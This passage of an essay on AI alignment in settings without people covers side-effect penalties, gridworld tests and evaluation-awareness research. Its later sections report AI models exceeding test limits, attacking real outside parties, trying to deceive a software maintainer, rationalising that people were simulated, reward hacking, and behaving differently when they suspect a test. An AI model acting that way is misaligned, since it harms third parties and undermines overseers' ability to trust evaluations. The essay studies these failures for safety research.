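Kosoy's tests identify stakeholders from the past, which protects the tests from an AI that might change or replace the people it serves. However, everyone born later depends on the goodwill of earlier people. Chlipala's rule includes newcomers of any species but excludes the dead as soon as they stop computing. It also gives an AI a reason to influence who passes the threshold, since the AI could remove a demanding group of stakeholders by joining them into a single unit.

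None of the tests removes the need to decide who should count. In PreDCA, that decision is built into the classifier that separates humans from other precursors. Kosoy suggests using a rough model of the human brain, but says she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier and would need help from outside computer science. Superimitation needs a threshold for agency and the right person in the room. Kosoy warns that other agents in the room could lead to an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an experiment merges a scientist with an insect.

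Chlipala decides who counts when he chooses the constants. He requires the rule to pick out people in our present circumstances. If a proposed value of $c$ left out most adults, we would change $c$ rather than conclude that most adults don't matter. People therefore still set the standard, as they do when we judge other worlds by our actual values.

A threshold has one practical advantage over a model of somebody's brain, because an engineer can see what changing it would do. If the AI's designers lowered $c$ until deer passed, they would know they had given deer a claim on the planet, even if they never sent the AI anywhere with deer.

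## Side-effect measures and test worlds that contain no people

We could also ask how much an AI disturbs its surroundings, which doesn't require deciding who counts. Researchers developed *side-effect measures* for agents that complete a task but damage other things on the way, such as a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. Listing everything the robot mustn't break is impractical, so the designers penalise disturbance in general. The formulas don't mention people, so they still apply in an environment without them.

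### What the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the difference, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred measure, *relative reachability*, compares the current state $x$ with the baseline $x'$. It averages the agent's loss of access over all $N$ possible states $y$:

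$$d_{RR}(x;x')=\frac1N\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(x';y)-R(x;y)\}$$

In this formula $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$; it isn't a reward. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can eventually get there and 0 if it can't, so the penalty is the share of all states that the agent has made unreachable for itself.

Take a room of six squares, where walking into the vase breaks it:

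| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

While the vase is whole, the agent can stand on any of the other five squares. Once it is broken, the agent can stand on all six. That makes 11 states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them, because it can always break the vase later. After breaking it, the agent can reach only six. Compared with standing still, the penalty for breaking the vase is

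$$d_{RR}=\frac{11-6}{11}\approx0.45$$

Walking around the vase keeps all 11 states within reach and incurs no penalty. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes two steps and is worth 8 before the penalty, while the detour takes four and is worth 6. The agent takes the detour if $\beta$ is above 4.4. But the designers can't just make $\beta$ enormous, because some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

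The same layout could be on a lifeless planet, with a boulder balanced on a ledge instead of the vase. If the AI knocks the boulder off and can't lift it back, it loses access to the same five states and gets the same penalty of 0.45. This simple version of the measure gives no penalty for moving a rock that the AI can put back. A discounted version, which also counts delays in reaching a state, penalizes that too.

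So relative reachability can distinguish between policies on a planet where definitions based on human wishes can't. But a welfarist would say nothing of value is lost when a boulder falls on an empty planet. Someone who values unseen beauty might welcome the 0.45 penalty, but it would be the same for an ugly boulder. On a planet with herds, the measure can also penalize too little. If the AI traps a deer for a day and the deer then recovers completely, the simple version adds no penalty for the deer's fear.

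### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure disturbance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call this *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn from $R_i$ over time if it took action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty and the agent's new reward are

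$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The low-impact term in Nayebi's framework has a similar form. Dividing by the sum makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$.

Suppose the room has two possible auxiliary goals. "Keep" earns 1 for every step that starts with the vase whole, and "smash" earns 1 for every step that starts with it broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties before scaling, added up along each route, are:

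| Auxiliary goals | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | 0 |
| Smash | 0.9 | 3.24 |
| Both | 9.9 | 3.24 |

An agent that stands still could earn 10 from "keep" ($1/(1-0.9)$), but after breaking the vase it would get only 1, so it loses 9. If "smash" were the only auxiliary goal, the agent would be penalized less for breaking the vase than for sparing it. Breaking the vase barely changes what the agent could earn from "smash", whereas each step of the detour changes that amount by moving the agent nearer to the vase or further away.

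In practice, the choice of auxiliary goals may require less care. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, a broken machine makes it harder to produce almost any kind of widget.

Even randomly chosen goals can depend only on what the designers' description of the planet includes. If it includes the position of every rock but not whether a deer is in pain, no goal drawn from it can depend on the deer's pain.

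The method's purpose also involves people. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will make mistakes in the reward function and correct them later, so the agent should stay able to pursue the correct one, whatever it turns out to be. If nobody built the AI and nobody will ever correct it, we can still calculate the penalty, but the original reason for it no longer applies because there is no correct reward function.

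### What people still have to choose

Choosing the baseline is difficult. An obvious candidate is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

They also tried comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In that test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. Turner and colleagues ran five such tests, and only one version of their agent passed them all. It used this baseline,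 looked ahead for delayed effects and penalised gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains matters because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

We call the sushi result a failure because the customer wants to eat. Without a customer, it is less obvious that the result is a failure. An AI that compared a lifeless planet with its starting state might try to prevent rockslides and stop the ice from melting in spring. The formula would reward this, and welfarism gives us no reason to object to it on an empty planet, even though it seems absurd.

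Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when the agent is already controlling something. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if the dam would burst as soon as the AI stopped adjusting the gates, the baseline is a flooded pasture, and the AI might receive almost no penalty for ruining the pasture in some other way.

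The formula for relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This would let designers protect vases more than gravel, but it would make the measure depend on people again. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which extends Turner's method, has a similar dependence. It adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, and somebody has to say which outcomes are undesirable.

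If nobody gave the AI a task either, $r$ is 0 everywhere and only the penalty remains. Under the last of the three baselines, doing nothing has no penalty, so it is always among the best policies, even when a flood is rising. Unlike intent alignment, then, a side-effect measure can still be used to evaluate policies when there is no principal, but it favors leaving everything alone.

### Rewarding people for having power

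Both measures concern what the *agent* can do. Suppose an AI locks someone in a room and keeps the key. The AI can open the door at any time, so the simple version of relative reachability assigns no penalty.

An objective based on human power would count this as a loss. In a basic version, the AI maximises the total power of all the humans in a set $H$:

$$W(\pi)=\sum_{h\in H}E_h(\pi)$$

Let $E_h$ be the number of bits needed to specify one of the outcomes that person $h$ can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If being locked up leaves them with two, they have 1 bit, and $W$ falls by 2.

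In a world without people the sum has no terms, so every policy scores 0, whether the AI guards the ice or melts it. Harms's measure gave the same result for a single principal who had died. Unlike a side-effect measure, $W$ does not penalize moving rocks, but it also gives the AI no reason to protect the herds.

Creating 100 people with eight options each would raise $W$ from 0 to 300, even if all eight options were miserable. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem with *empowerment*, which measures an agent's control over its own future. An agent might have just as much control after replacing the sushi with a vase, so a penalty for losing empowerment wouldn't cover the loss of the sushi. Similarly, $W$ wouldn't fall if the AI replaced eight things people wanted to do with eight they didn't want to do.

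### Small worlds with a hidden score

Researchers have long tested agents in worlds without people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of simple grids, each for a different safety problem. The agent learns from a visible reward function $R$, but the researchers judge it by a *performance function* $R^*$, which it never sees. $R^*$ measures both whether the agent achieves its objective and whether it does so safely.

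In one grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. $R$ is higher for the short route, while $R^*$ is higher for the long one.

Nobody in the grid owns the box or wants to use it. Most of the grids contain no humans, so the removal test changes nothing inside them, and pushing the box into the corner still gets a low score. But if we also remove the designers, the walls, the box and even the visible reward can stay, yet nothing makes a box in a corner worse than a box in the open. Krakovna and colleagues say that $R^*$ represents "the designer's true preferences". The grids are therefore like the game of Go, where people outside the agent's world choose what counts as success.

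Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing is safe in their grids but can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A designer who wanted the box moved could accept this scoring, but one who cared only about safety would have to change it.

A grid called Absent Supervisor represents a person only by a signal. The agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when the signal shows that a supervisor is present, but $R^*$ penalizes the shortcut either way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents based on language models on this grid. On average, they scored 25.8 on the visible reward and 12.3 on the hidden one.

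Other researchers have turned the grids into more realistic tasks. In one of the original grids, an item gives the agent 5 visible points but makes 90 per cent of its later actions random, and the hidden score subtracts those 5 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives language models a description of this grid that never mentions the danger, then puts the same kinds of hazard into tasks such as migrating an imaginary database or handling support tickets from imaginary customers.

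### Telling a model that the target is real

Current language models can act on the real internet, so testers often give them simulated targets instead. But a model might treat real people as part of the simulation, as happened in July 2026 during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model exceeded the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

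Mythos 5 had called the people involved "personas", which suggested that it attacked because it thought they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the incident. They stopped the record just before the attack and had the model continue from a summary, as models normally do on long tasks. They rewrote wording that misleadingly called people simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A program without internet access made up the results of whatever the model did next.

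Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers instead showed it the same information and asked about an attack, it needed only about four additions to say, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to three of 25 runs.

This is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known that someone was there. It isn't conclusive, because the maintainer in the replay was simulated, and a model that doubted the additions would have been right. But the model's reasons for doubt were often poor. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many real programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid arguments always supported the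 conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task.

They then ran 100 other simulated scenarios on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and four other models in 0.3 to 8 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

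### What a simulated test measures

Nobody could get hurt in these scenarios, so every model passed if alignment only means not harming people. But the models broke limits set by testers outside the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues count GPT-6 Astra's attacks as violations even though it usually wrote that its surroundings were fake. Breaking those limits, like pushing the box into the corner, is wrong by the standards of people outside the world.

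AISI is also interested in how models will behave on long, unsupervised tasks. This relates to the dispositional reading of alignment, on which an AI's behavior in a world without people matters as evidence of what it would do among people. The evidence is good only if the model would behave the same way in both settings, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

A model that suspects its targets are fictional may attack when it would have spared real people, which makes it look worse than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may hold back an attack if it suspects that researchers are checking its alignment.

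Both kinds of suspicion are now common in some models. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the others. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but recognised one 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked less.

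Suppose a model is equally likely to be one that never attacks or one that attacks 60 per cent of the time, but only when it doesn't suspect a test. We run ten independent tests and see no attacks.

| How often the model suspects a test | Chance that the second kind of model passes all ten | Our confidence that the model never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | About 0.0001 | Over 99.9 per cent |
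| 95 per cent | About 0.74 | About 58 per cent |

If a model is suspicious, ten clean results raise our confidence only a little above the 50 per cent we started with. Real models may not be this calculating, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models attack less because they are better aligned or better at recognising tests. The same doubt applies to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, which placed four models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

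Bad results are harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when they aren't in one. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 per cent of its models' internal work outside tests. Testers can also wrongly believe that a test is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in all four.

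These cases also point to a risk in definitions that let an AI do anything where there are no people. Such a definition would give an AI that is strongly driven to finish its task an incentive to conclude that nobody is there. If it reasoned as Mythos 5 did, it might find a grave marker in the ice and dismiss it as part of a test.
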